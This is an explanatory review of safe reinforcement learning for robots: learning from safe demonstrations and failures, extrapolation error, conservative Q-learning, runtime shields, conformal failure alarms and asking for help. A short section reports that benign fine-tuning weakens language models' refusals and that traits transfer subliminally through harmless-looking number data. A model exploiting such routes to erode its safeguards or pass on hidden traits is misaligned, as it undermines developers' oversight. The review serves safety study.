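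One network in SafeQIL estimates how closely each state resembles the demonstrated ones. The agent learns from the ordinary reward in familiar states but receives a penalty instead in unfamiliar ones. Training also pushes the value of its actions in unfamiliar states below the value of a similar demonstrated step. An agent that has strayed therefore has an incentive to return to familiar states.

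The tests used four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated safety problems. People used a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations of each task, none of which violated a constraint. The agent then practised in the simulator without any signal for constraint violations. The baseline was SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained with no constraint.

| Task | Cost, SAC | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, SAC | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
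|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 49.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 392.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92%, but the humans had a cost of 0 on every task and earned more reward on three of the four. Pessimism made the agent much less useful and still didn't make it safe. It is also unclear how much the limit on values contributed. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it on the first task, the average cost fell slightly, from 34.2 to 29.0, but the cost varied much more between the three training runs.

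### What a few crashes add

Meng, Vemprala and colleagues (2023), in *ConBaT*, also gave their system examples of failure. They first trained a network to imitate safe runs of a simulated car. Then they added a *critic*, a network that scores how safe a state is, and trained it on both safe runs and crashes. Each run needs only one label, safe or unsafe. The critic learns to give positive scores to states in safe runs and a negative score to the final state of each crash. Training also penalises sharp drops in score from one step to the next, so the states just before a crash tend to get low scores too. During use, the system adjusts any action that the critic predicts will lead to a negative score.

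In a racing simulator, the car crashed in all 128 test runs when it used imitation alone. With a critic trained on 5% of the available unsafe runs, it crashed in 7, and with a critic trained on all of them, it crashed in 1. Between those two amounts, the number of crashes rose and fell by only a few, so most of the benefit came from the first 5%.

In a second simulator, which used a map of a real office, the car had to steer by laser scans. Meng and colleagues varied the number of unsafe examples from 21 to 2,131 and compared the system with alternatives that included imitation, reinforcement learning and classical control. With 21 unsafe examples, the system had a higher share of safe runs than all but one of the alternatives, and with 106 it had the highest share.

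These cars had to learn about only one kind of accident, hitting the edge of the track or an obstacle. A delivery robot would probably need separate examples for lorries, stairs and lift doors. Even with one kind of accident, what is learned on one track doesn't always transfer to another. The racing critic, trained on a single track, prevented every crash on a second track, but the car still crashed in 62% of runs on a third.

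### When a bad action looks good

Safe data cause a different problem when a company wants a policy that is better than its drivers. In *offline reinforcement learning*, an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and runs no new trials. It uses the recorded rewards to estimate the value of each action, then chooses the actions with the highest estimates. Q-learning, the basis of many such methods, repeatedly moves each estimate towards a target:

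$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The target is the reward $r$ for the step plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The maximum covers all actions, including those nobody took in that state.

Suppose human drivers always waited at the entrance to the loading bay, and waiting is worth 1. Driving through would be worth −100, but no log contains an example. The network still estimates its value, and the estimate happens to be 2, so the policy drives through.

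The error in that one action's estimate then spreads to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no other rewards on the way, the target one step earlier is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, when it should be 0.99. Ten steps earlier, the estimate is 1.81 instead of 0.90. If the robot can turn there into another street worth 1.5, accurate estimates would make it turn. With the wrong estimates, it heads for the loading bay, a plan whose true value is about −90.

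Fujimoto, Meger and Precup named this *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). Even if the network doesn't overestimate values on average, taking the maximum favors the actions it does overestimate. Suppose the recorded action is worth 1, ten unrecorded actions are all worth 0, and the network's errors on those ten are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one unrecorded action looks better than the recorded one is about 82%.

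In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that overestimates an action's value tries it, and the result corrects the estimate. An offline algorithm never gets that correction because it learns only from data already collected. For a delivery robot, getting the correction would mean having an accident.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained a standard algorithm, DDPG, on three fixed sources of data:

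- **A varied dataset.** Another agent had collected it over a million steps, with a lot of random variation in its actions.
- **A shared dataset.** Two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data at the same time, but only one of them chose the actions.
- **Expert data.** A fully trained agent had recorded a million steps.

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data. When both agents trained on the same data with the same algorithm, the gap was large in every trial. With the expert data, the offline agent learned nothing useful. It soon preferred actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates grew out of control. Perfect data did not prevent this because it did not show the value of any bad action.

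The same paper's remedy is to choose only among actions similar to those in the data. One network proposes actions that could plausibly appear in the data for the current state, and the policy picks the one with the highest estimated value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a finite problem where each action has a fixed result, an idealised version starting from any recorded state does at least as well as the policy that collected the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) repeated the comparison on Atari games. The existing algorithms again did worse than the policy that had collected their data, and a version of the restricted method did better than all of those algorithms.

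### Pessimism and what it costs

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) keeps every action available but lowers the estimates of unrecorded ones. Training minimises the usual error on the recorded steps plus a penalty:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

The first term lowers the value of actions drawn from a chosen distribution $\mu$, such as those the policy currently prefers. The second raises the value of recorded actions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains why the penalty mostly affects unrecorded actions. The recorded rewards keep the value estimates for recorded actions from falling too far, but there are no rewards to do this for unrecorded actions.

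At the loading bay, the penalty might lower the estimate for driving through from 2 to −1, while waiting stays close to 1, so the robot waits. The new estimate is still wrong by 99 points, but the robot only needs to rank the two actions correctly. With a suitable $\alpha$, the estimated value of the whole policy is a lower bound on its true value, so the policy should perform at least as well as estimated.

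The method also undervalues good actions that are rare in the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a formula for the size of the effect when the network makes no approximation errors. If the policy always takes one action, and that action makes up a share $p$ of the recorded choices in that state, the underestimate is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{p}-1$$

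This value is 1 for an action that the drivers chose half the time and 99 for one they chose 1% of the time. If a few drivers discovered a safe and faster back street, a strong penalty could make the robot ignore it. The same paper mixed expert and random data for two simulated walking robots and found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random data grew, probably in part because the expert's actions became rarer.

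A policy that stays close to its training data is also only as safe as that data. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *conservative* datasets, which have less reward and fewer violations than the best safe policy would, from *tempting* ones, which have more reward but also more violations. A policy that stays close to a conservative dataset earns less reward than it safely could, while one trained to match a tempting dataset copies its violations.

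Giving more weight to the safe and rewarding runs worked when the dataset covered a full range of behaviour, but it didn't work well on a tempting dataset, which lacked such runs. Yao and colleagues therefore trained a generator to produce new low-cost, high-reward runs, partly by joining pieces of recorded ones. Their policies did better on both safety and reward than the methods they compared. But the networks that generate and label the new runs learn from the original dataset, so they can't reliably add a danger that it never contained.

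### Agents that forget what hurt them

An agent that learns by trial and error does collect examples of danger, at least at first. As it improves, it has fewer accidents, so its recent experience starts to look like safe data.

Suppose a robot is trained only on its latest 100,000 steps. Early on, it crashes once in every 100 steps, so the data include about 1,000 crashes. Later it crashes once in a million steps, and about 90% of the time the data include none. Training keeps adjusting the network to fit the remaining data, and its estimates for situations no longer in the data drift. Eventually the robot may enter one of those situations again, crash and relearn to avoid it.

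An agent that learns to avoid crashes stops collecting examples of them, and can then forget to avoid them. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, compare this to a car that must hit a few pedestrians every so often to keep avoiding them. A larger penalty for crashes doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty is stored with the crash examples and is lost when they are discarded from memory. Keeping all past experience only slows the forgetting, since crashes become an ever smaller share of the total. A table with a separate entry for each state wouldn't forget, but a neural network uses the same weights for many states, so training on safe states can change what it learned about dangerous ones.

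Their remedy is a second network, the *fear model*, which predicts whether a catastrophe is likely within a set number of steps. Whenever the agent has a catastrophe, the algorithm saves the states that led up to it in a permanent *danger buffer*. Other states go into a safe buffer. Half of each training batch for the fear model comes from the danger buffer, however rare catastrophes have become. The agent then learns from a modified target:

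$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

$F(s')$ is the fear model's output for the next state, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

The extra penalty changes the objective, so it could make the agent worse at its task. Lipton and colleagues prove that the agent loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ in average reward if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and at least one optimal policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in danger states. With $\lambda=5$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. The limit is much weaker for a task such as surgery, where even the best policy has to work close to disaster.

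In two small test problems, including the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the ordinary agent kept returning to catastrophes for as long as it was learning, while agents with a fear model learned to avoid them indefinitely. In the Atari games, each lost life counted as a catastrophe. The fear model raised the score in Seaquest and Asteroids, and it also reduced the number of lost lives in Asteroids. The largest improvement was in Freeway.

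The fear model also had to predict catastrophes far enough in advance. When it covered only the last few steps before a catastrophe, the penalty applied too late for the agent to escape, and the method didn't seem to help.

A fear model can help an agent remember a danger only after the agent has experienced a catastrophe. That is acceptable in Asteroids, but a company can't let a delivery robot hit people to collect examples for the danger buffer. The model also has no examples of catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

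### A second policy that looks for trouble

Perfect memory wouldn't fully remove the problem, because an algorithm also has to estimate how safe its current policy is, and that becomes harder as violations become rarer. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. Safer behaviour leads to worse estimates of danger, which can make the behaviour less safe again.

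They measure danger from a state $x$ by

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. With $\gamma=0.99$, a certain violation 10 steps away gives 0.90, one 100 steps away gives 0.37, and no violation ever gives 0. They prove that an upper bound on the relative error of this estimate grows as the policy becomes safer, under some assumptions about how the system moves.

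Suppose the algorithm estimates $F$ from 100 runs that all continue until a violation. The estimate is typically off by about 0.9% if the chance of a violation is 10% per step, and by about 5.8% if the chance is 1%. The bound rises much faster, from about 2% to 283%, so it overstates the error here. In real training, though, many runs end before any violation occurs, and those runs don't show how far away one was.

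Yang and colleagues train a second policy to violate the constraint while staying similar to the main one. If more than 95% of recent states appear safe, the second policy collects half of the data, and the total amount stays the same. It might cut straight through a hazard that the main policy steers around. Importance sampling, which testers also use when they deliberately pick difficult situations, corrects for the unusual mix of data.

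They tested the method on 14 Safety-Gymnasium environments, some with wheeled robots avoiding hazards and others with walking robots under a speed limit. Violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all the environments without the second policy, and the share was about ten times as high in most of them with it. In the four environments where they measured the error in $F$ after training, it was much smaller with the second policy.

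The main policy had the lowest average cost of the nine algorithms compared, and its average reward nearly matched the highest. The version without the second policy earned about the same reward, but its cost still rose suddenly at times at the end of training. The two versions otherwise used the same method, so this is good evidence that more examples of violations helped. But the second policy violates constraints by design, so Yang and colleagues intend the method for simulators.

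### Harmless text that changes a language model

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and customers may then fine-tune those models for their own purposes. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken those refusals, although less than fine-tuning on harmful data does. This resembles the forgetting in Atari agents, because the later data no longer reinforce the earlier lesson. The language model stops seeing examples of danger because someone chose a new dataset, however, and not because it became safer, as the Atari agent did.

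In *subliminal learning*, one model picks up another's trait from data that look harmless to a human reader. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes became enthusiastic about cats too. The effect appeared in several OpenAI models and in a smaller open one, Qwen2.5-7B. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, so the risk may depend on how developers train the model. Adding examples of danger would help with the delivery robot's logs, which lack them, but it wouldn't remove a trait hidden in the numbers.

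### Collecting examples of danger without the damage

Robots can learn a lot from a small number of failures, but collecting that data can itself be risky, as Yifru and Baheri (2024) point out in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method needs only small sets of safe and unsafe runs to start with. Engineers write the form of the constraint without setting its numerical values. The algorithm then alternates between training a policy and estimating those values, while a person labels the policy's new runs as safe or unsafe.

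Each label is much more informative when the form of the rule is fixed. Suppose the rule is "stay at least $d$ metres from people", and the drivers' closest pass was at 1.2 m. Their safe logs show only that $d$ is at most 1.2. If the robot then passes at 0.6 m, a pedestrian has to step aside, and an engineer labels that run unsafe, $d$ must be between 0.6 and 1.2. A pass at 0.9 m that everyone considers fine lowers the upper limit to 0.9. If each label halves the range, seven are enough to narrow it from 1.2 m to less than 1 cm.

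The 0.6 m pass was a *near miss*, an event that came close to causing harm but didn't. Near misses are useful because they lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and they usually happen more often than accidents. But the rule fitted to them must have the right form. If the safe distance depends on speed and the rule sets a single distance, near misses at walking pace will give a value that is too small for a faster robot.

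A simulator can generate any number of crashes. The experiments with ConBaT and the violation-seeking policy both relied on simulated crashes, and neither tested the finished policy on a real robot. Engineers can use near misses on real streets to check which causes of real crashes the simulator leaves out.

Someone also has to notice the near misses. The log doesn't flag that the robot passed the child it hadn't detected, so an engineer would learn of it only from the video or a complaint by the child's parents.

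## Runtime filters, fallbacks and calls for help

A *runtime filter*, also called a shield, checks actions while the robot is moving, whereas an engineer reading logs finds a near miss only afterward. The policy proposes an action, a model predicts where that action would lead, and the filter either permits the action or replaces it with a safer one. The filter works with any policy network because it checks only the proposed actions.

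### A speed limit that shrinks near a wall

A filter that checks only whether the next position is allowed can act too late. A robot 0.6 m from a wall hasn't broken a half-metre rule, but if it is moving at 3 m/s it can't stop in time. Control engineers deal with this by using a *control barrier function* $h(s)$, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, give the standard condition:

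$$\dot h(s)+\alpha(h(s))\ \ge\ 0$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is any continuous, strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The closer the robot gets to the boundary, the more slowly it must approach. At the boundary, $h$ may not fall, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

Suppose the delivery robot must keep 0.5 m from a wall. With $x$ as the distance to the wall, $h=x-0.5$. If the robot drives straight at the wall at speed $v$, then $\dot h=-v$. Choosing $\alpha(h)=h$, in metres per second, turns the condition into a speed limit:

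$$v\ \le\ x-0.5$$

The robot may drive at up to 1 m/s when it is 1.5 m away and up to 0.1 m/s when it is 0.6 m away. If it always drives at the limit, it gets ever closer to the half-metre line without crossing it.

Now suppose the distance sensor reads 0.6 m too far:

| True distance | Speed limit with a correct sensor | Measured distance with the faulty sensor | Speed limit with the faulty sensor |
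|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1 m/s | 2.1 m | 1.6 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 1.1 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 0 (contact) | – | 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s |

The robot starts 1.5 m away, drives at the limit, and touches the wall after about 2.8 seconds, still moving at 0.1 m/s. At that moment the filter calculates $h=0.1$ m and reports the constraint as met. An error of less than 0.5 m would have reduced the margin without causing contact, so engineers who know the sensor's largest error can add it to the margin.

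The calculation also assumes that the robot changes speed the instant it receives a command. Suppose a wet floor limits its braking to 0.5 m/s². At 2.5 m from the wall, the filter permits 2 m/s, but at that speed the robot needs 4 m to stop. A better barrier function would account for braking, but its designer would need to know the braking limit. Kwon and colleagues note that learning a valid barrier function is often difficult when the dynamics are uncertain, because it usually requires an explicit model or reliable bounds on the hidden quantities.

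### Checking that there is a way back

For a walking robot or a car in traffic, a suitable $h$ can be very hard to find. An older alternative is to simulate whether the robot could still save itself. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, combined a learned policy with a *backup policy* that brings the robot to a state where it can safely remain, such as standing upright or hovering. At every step, the filter does the following:

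1. It simulates the learned policy's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to a fixed number of steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches a safe resting state without breaking the constraint on the way, the filter permits the proposed action.
4. If not, the robot carries out the backup policy's action instead.

The delivery robot's backup policy could be to brake hard. If the trained policy proposes speeding up towards a crossing, the filter permits this only if braking one step later would still stop the robot safely. The safety proof uses induction. It assumes that the robot starts in a state from which the backup would succeed and that the model is correct. Every permitted action then leads to another such state, so the robot can still use the backup if the next proposal fails the check.

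Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move right while balancing a pole, without letting the pole lean more than 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees). He trained the policy on runs of 200 steps. In runs of that length it was perfectly safe, with or without the shield. When he extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy's measured probability of safety fell to essentially zero, while the shielded policy's stayed at 100%. (The paper defines this as the share of visited states that are safe. A policy that is safe for its first 200 steps would score at least 20% on that definition, so the figure probably counts whole runs.)

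The shield slowed the cart, which at 200 steps had not travelled as far as the unshielded one. A version without the part of the backup policy that returns the cart to rest hardly moved. The test also favoured the shield in one respect. Longer runs took the policy out of its training data, but the cart and pole still obeyed the same equations, so the filter's model stayed accurate.

### A filter on imitation policies

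Policies trained on demonstrations often propose a whole chunk of actions at once. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) adds a safety filter to such policies. The filter calculates a region containing everything the robot could touch while carrying out the next part of the chunk, including between time steps, and checks it for obstacles. It also searches for a stopping manoeuvre the robot could begin afterwards. If the region contains an obstacle or the search fails, the robot follows the stopping manoeuvre found on the previous round.

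The tests included two mazes and a task in which a robot arm moves a can from a cluttered table to a bin. In the results table, a "safe success" is a run that reaches the goal without breaking any constraint. The two policies are a diffusion policy and ACT, another network that predicts chunks of actions.

| Task and policy | Successes, no filter | Safe successes, no filter | Safe successes, with filter |
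|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 97% |
| Large maze, diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 95% |
| Can, diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| Can, ACT | 74% | 62% | 58% |

No filtered run had a collision. In the mazes, the planner that supplied the stopping manoeuvres reached the goal only 58% and 49% of the time when used alone, so the combination did much better than either part. But the maze results aren't evidence that policies trained on safe data can act unsafely, because the training data there included collisions with walls.

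The arm is the better test, since its policies learned only from safe demonstrations, 184 in total, and still learned to push the clutter aside. The filter stopped that and raised the diffusion policy's safe successes by ten points, but ACT's fell by four. With 250 runs per figure, a four-point difference could easily be chance. Filtering also lengthened the diffusion policy's average run from 723 steps to 1,385.

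Jung and colleagues also ran the filter on a real arm that moved a bottle among wine glasses. The filter was fast enough, taking about 0.4 seconds per plan, but they published no success rates for that test.

### A filter whose model adapts

These filters all use a fixed model of how the robot moves. Kwon and colleagues wanted one that would keep working when friction, mass or gravity changed without the robot being able to measure it. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

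$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

The $g_i$ are networks trained in advance on a million recorded steps. During use, the software refits only the weights $b_i$ to the robot's latest movements. A slippery floor produces different weights from a dry one, and neither the networks nor the policy needs retraining.

The filter draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts how much clearance each would leave beyond the required margin. It scores each action by subtracting $2\Gamma$ from that clearance, where $\Gamma$ is an error allowance based on how wrong recent predictions were. If an action is predicted to leave the delivery robot 0.3 m beyond its half-metre margin and $\Gamma$ is 0.1 m, it scores 0.1 m and passes. On an unfamiliar floor where $\Gamma$ has grown to 0.2 m, the same action scores −0.1 m and fails. If every candidate fails, the robot carries out the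 one with the highest score, which may still be unsafe.

Suppose predictions exceed the error allowance on at most a fraction $\delta$ of steps, and no safe action is available on a fraction $\bar\epsilon$. Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is then at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$$

With $\delta=2\%$, the value used in the experiments, and $\bar\epsilon=5\%$, the limit is 6.9%. Even when an accurate model keeps $\delta$ small, there may be no safe action available.

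They combined the filter with a change to training that discourages actions with a high expected cost. The table shows what share of steps had a violation near the end of training with PPO-Lag, a standard algorithm for constrained problems. The ranges in the last column cover four choices for the number of candidate actions.

| Task | PPO-Lag | With safer training | With safer training and filter |
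|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot circling within boundaries | 13.38% | 2.15% | 2.03–4.25% |
| Car circling within boundaries | 2.57% | 1.74% | 0.93–1.49% |
| Car reaching a goal among hazards | 3.36% | 3.60% | 3.43–3.79% |

For the simple robot, nearly all of the improvement came from the change in training. The filter clearly helped the circling car, but neither the filter nor the change in training helped the car among hazards. Each figure averages only three training runs, so small differences mean little. Plain PPO-Lag also had an advantage because it received the true values of the hidden quantities.

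Kwon and colleagues then tested policies based on a different algorithm. They added obstacles and set friction, gravity and the other quantities outside their training range. They report that the combined method balanced reward and violations well on all tasks. The full check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute. These tests were all in simulation.

### Training with the filter on or off

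Training a policy with the filter on also changes what the policy learns. Suppose the policy proposes approaching a wall at 2 m/s, the filter cuts this to 1 m/s, and the delivery succeeds. If the training algorithm credits the reward to the proposed 2 m/s, the policy learns that driving fast at walls works well. If it credits the 1 m/s that the robot drove, the policy learns nothing about what 2 m/s would have done. In both cases the filter keeps dangerous outcomes out of the training data, so the policy may not slow down near walls when a sensor fault disables the filter. Engineers can reduce this problem by penalising the policy each time the filter has to intervene.

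Training with the filter off has a different drawback. The filter first intervenes when the policy is in use, and each intervention can put the robot in a situation that the training data lack. The policy may also keep proposing the same forbidden plan, which is probably why the filtered arm took so long with the can. ActSafeGuard, too, did far worse at placing the shoe when its model couldn't learn how its actions would be corrected. Better training seems to reduce the conflict between policy and filter. In the large maze, the filter intervened less often on a fully trained diffusion policy than on an early version, although nothing in the training rewarded safety.

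### What a filter inherits

Each of these filters needs a written constraint, a model and correct sensing:

| Filter | Written constraint | Model | What it has to sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function at the wall | Stay 0.5 m away | Speed follows commands at once | Distance to the wall |
| Model predictive shielding | Pole leans at most 0.15 radians | Known equations of motion | Position, angle and speeds |
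| RAIL | No forbidden contact, joint limits | Shape of the arm, largest joint acceleration | Position of every object |
| Adaptive shielding | Keep clear of hazards | Networks trained on recorded runs | Recent movements, nearby obstacles |

A runtime filter can fail in the same ways as written rules and learned policies. It permits whatever its written constraint permits, including edge cases the constraint misses. If its model is learned from data, the model can be wrong in situations missing from that data. Even RAIL, which relies mostly on geometry, takes its limit on joint acceleration from the demonstrations and adds a small allowance. An arm that accelerates beyond that limit could leave the region the filter checked.

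None of the four would have protected the child the delivery robot's detector missed. A filter still matters because it keeps the policy's strange proposals from causing harm, as long as the constraint, the model and the sensors are right.

### Warnings learned from failures

A detector of unfamiliar situations could cover some of the remaining cases by raising an alarm whenever the robot's state is too far from anything in its safe data. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. The detector performed poorly because unfamiliar situations are common and mostly harmless. New starting positions were often far from any recorded flight and set off false alarms.

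Their own method also learns from failures. A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one at the moment it becomes unsafe. The states where the runs were stopped form a collection of known failures, and the system raises an alarm when the robot's state gets too close to one of them. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold for the alarm.

The idea behind it is a fact about ranks. If 51 numbers come from the same source in random order, the last is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, or any other rank. Suppose the person has stopped 50 runs and the engineers want the alarm to miss at most 5% of future failures:

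1. For each of the 50 failure states, they measure the distance to its nearest neighbour among the other 49.
2. They sort these distances and take the one at position 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, rounded up to 49. This is the alarm radius.
3. In use, the system raises an alarm whenever the robot is within that radius of any known failure.

A new failure from the same source falls within the radius at least 49/51, or 96%, of the time. Feldman and colleagues prove that this holds for any measure of distance and any distribution of failures. The 5% limit on misses is an average over possible sets of 50 failures, so a particular set can do somewhat better or worse. Having few failures limits the guarantee, since with 25 the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/26, or about 4%.

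To reduce false alarms, the researchers also subtracted the distance to the nearest safe state, which keeps the guarantee. They tested this version on a quadcopter that used a camera to fly through a gate. One researcher watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. Over 20 repetitions with 30 of those failures each, the average share of undetected failures stayed below the chosen level for every image encoding method.

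The guarantee requires future failures to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If the two distributions differ by a total variation distance $d$, the share of missed failures is at most

$$\epsilon+\frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d-d^2)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chosen level and $N$ the number of recorded failures. (The theorem as printed has its inequality sign the wrong way round, but its proof supports this direction.) With $\epsilon=5\%$, $N=50$ and $d=0.1$, the limit rises to

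$$0.05+\tfrac{50}{51}\times 0.19\approx 0.236$$

The guarantee has weakened from missing at most one failure in 20 to missing at most about one in four, though the actual miss rate may be lower. The simpler inequality for total variation distance, from the start of this reference, gives a tighter upper bound of 15% in the same case. Only a shift among the *failures* weakens the guarantee, so a change that brings new streets but the same kinds of accident leaves it almost intact.

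Feldman and colleagues flew the quadcopter in a room with pillars on both sides, with the alarm calibrated to a 5% miss rate. When all the recorded flights had started on one side, the share of missed failures rose sharply as more test flights started on the other. When a quarter of the recorded flights had started on the other side, the share stayed near 5% regardless of the mix in the test. The alarm still works when known kinds of failure become more or less common, but it misses kinds that nobody has recorded.

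An alarm can serve as a constraint, which forbids the robot to enter the area that sets it off, or as a trigger for a backup. In a simulation where the quadcopter didn't know about the obstacles, it crashed in 52% of flights without protection. Adding the alarm area as a constraint reduced this only to 32%, because the new flight paths avoided the known failure states and hit the corners of the obstacles instead. This is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy, and it arose without any search for loopholes. When the alarm instead triggered a backup that steered towards a previously recorded safe flight, the quadcopter crashed in 14% of flights. The backup works better because the quadcopter flies as it did in the recordings until the alarm sounds, so the alarm's calibration still applies up to that point.

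### Stopping, and a city without traffic lights

After an alarm, the robot needs a *fallback*. Bastani says a good fallback leaves the robot in a state where it can safely stay. A quadcopter can hover safely until its battery runs low. A car that stops in a live traffic lane may not be safe there, but pulling over can be far worse. A Cruise car dragged a woman trapped underneath it when it tried to pull over. Many robots therefore stop and ask a person what to do.

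On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark across a large part of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Because so many signals had failed at once, these requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer blocked streets that were already congested.

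A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and 20 people take 30 seconds per answer. They can handle 2,400 requests an hour and receive 500, so they are idle most of the time. In a blackout, each moving car asks four times an hour. The staff can now keep only 600 cars moving, since 600 × 4 = 2,400. The other 400 are standing in the street at any moment, and each request takes about 10 minutes. (These are invented figures, not Waymo's.)

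Every car in this example behaves cautiously, and a test of a single car would find nothing wrong. The problem is the assumption that requests for help are independent. Doubling the staff would solve it here, but most of them would be idle on an ordinary day. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That reduces the number of requests but makes the cars rely more on their own judgement. Engineers could also have a car wait somewhere harmless when the queue is long, if it can find such a place without help.

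### When asking for help is enough

Theorists have studied when a machine can avoid irreversible mistakes by asking. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, published in 2024, Benjamin Plaut and co-authors consider an agent that faces one situation after another. Each time, it either acts or asks a mentor what to do. If $\mu(x_t,a_t)$ is the chance that action $a_t$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x_t$, the agent tries to maximise the chance of avoiding it every time:

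$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu(x_t,a_t)$$

The probability of avoiding a catastrophe over many decisions is the product of the probabilities of avoiding one at each decision, so even a small constant risk is unacceptable in the long run. An agent with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without a catastrophe. To survive indefinitely, it has to keep reducing its risk per decision.

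Without further assumptions, any algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, since earlier answers may not help with each new situation. A better result is possible under two assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must be simple enough for a standard learning algorithm to learn, and answers must carry over between similar situations. If the agent applies the mentor's answer from one situation to another at distance $D$, the added risk must be at most $L\cdot D$ for some fixed number $L$. The agent can then ask whenever its intended action has no nearby precedent. Over time, the share of decisions on which it asks approaches zero, as does its disadvantage compared with the mentor.

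*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) extends this to problems where actions change what the agent faces later, sometimes irreversibly. Under similar assumptions, the agent earns nearly as much reward as the mentor over a long run, and the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than the number of decisions it makes. If the number of questions grew as the square root of the number of decisions, for example, the agent would ask 1,000 questions in its first million decisions and 9,000 more in the next 99 million.

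Several of the failures described earlier would break these assumptions. To the delivery robot, a street with an undetected child looks almost the same as an empty one, so $D$ is tiny even though the difference in risk is large. The theory also compares the agent with its mentor, so it offers no protection when the mentor is wrong, as Waymo's human agent was about a school bus. The models also assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. The theorems limit how many questions each agent asks over its lifetime, but a thousand cars can stay within that limit and still all ask at the same moment.
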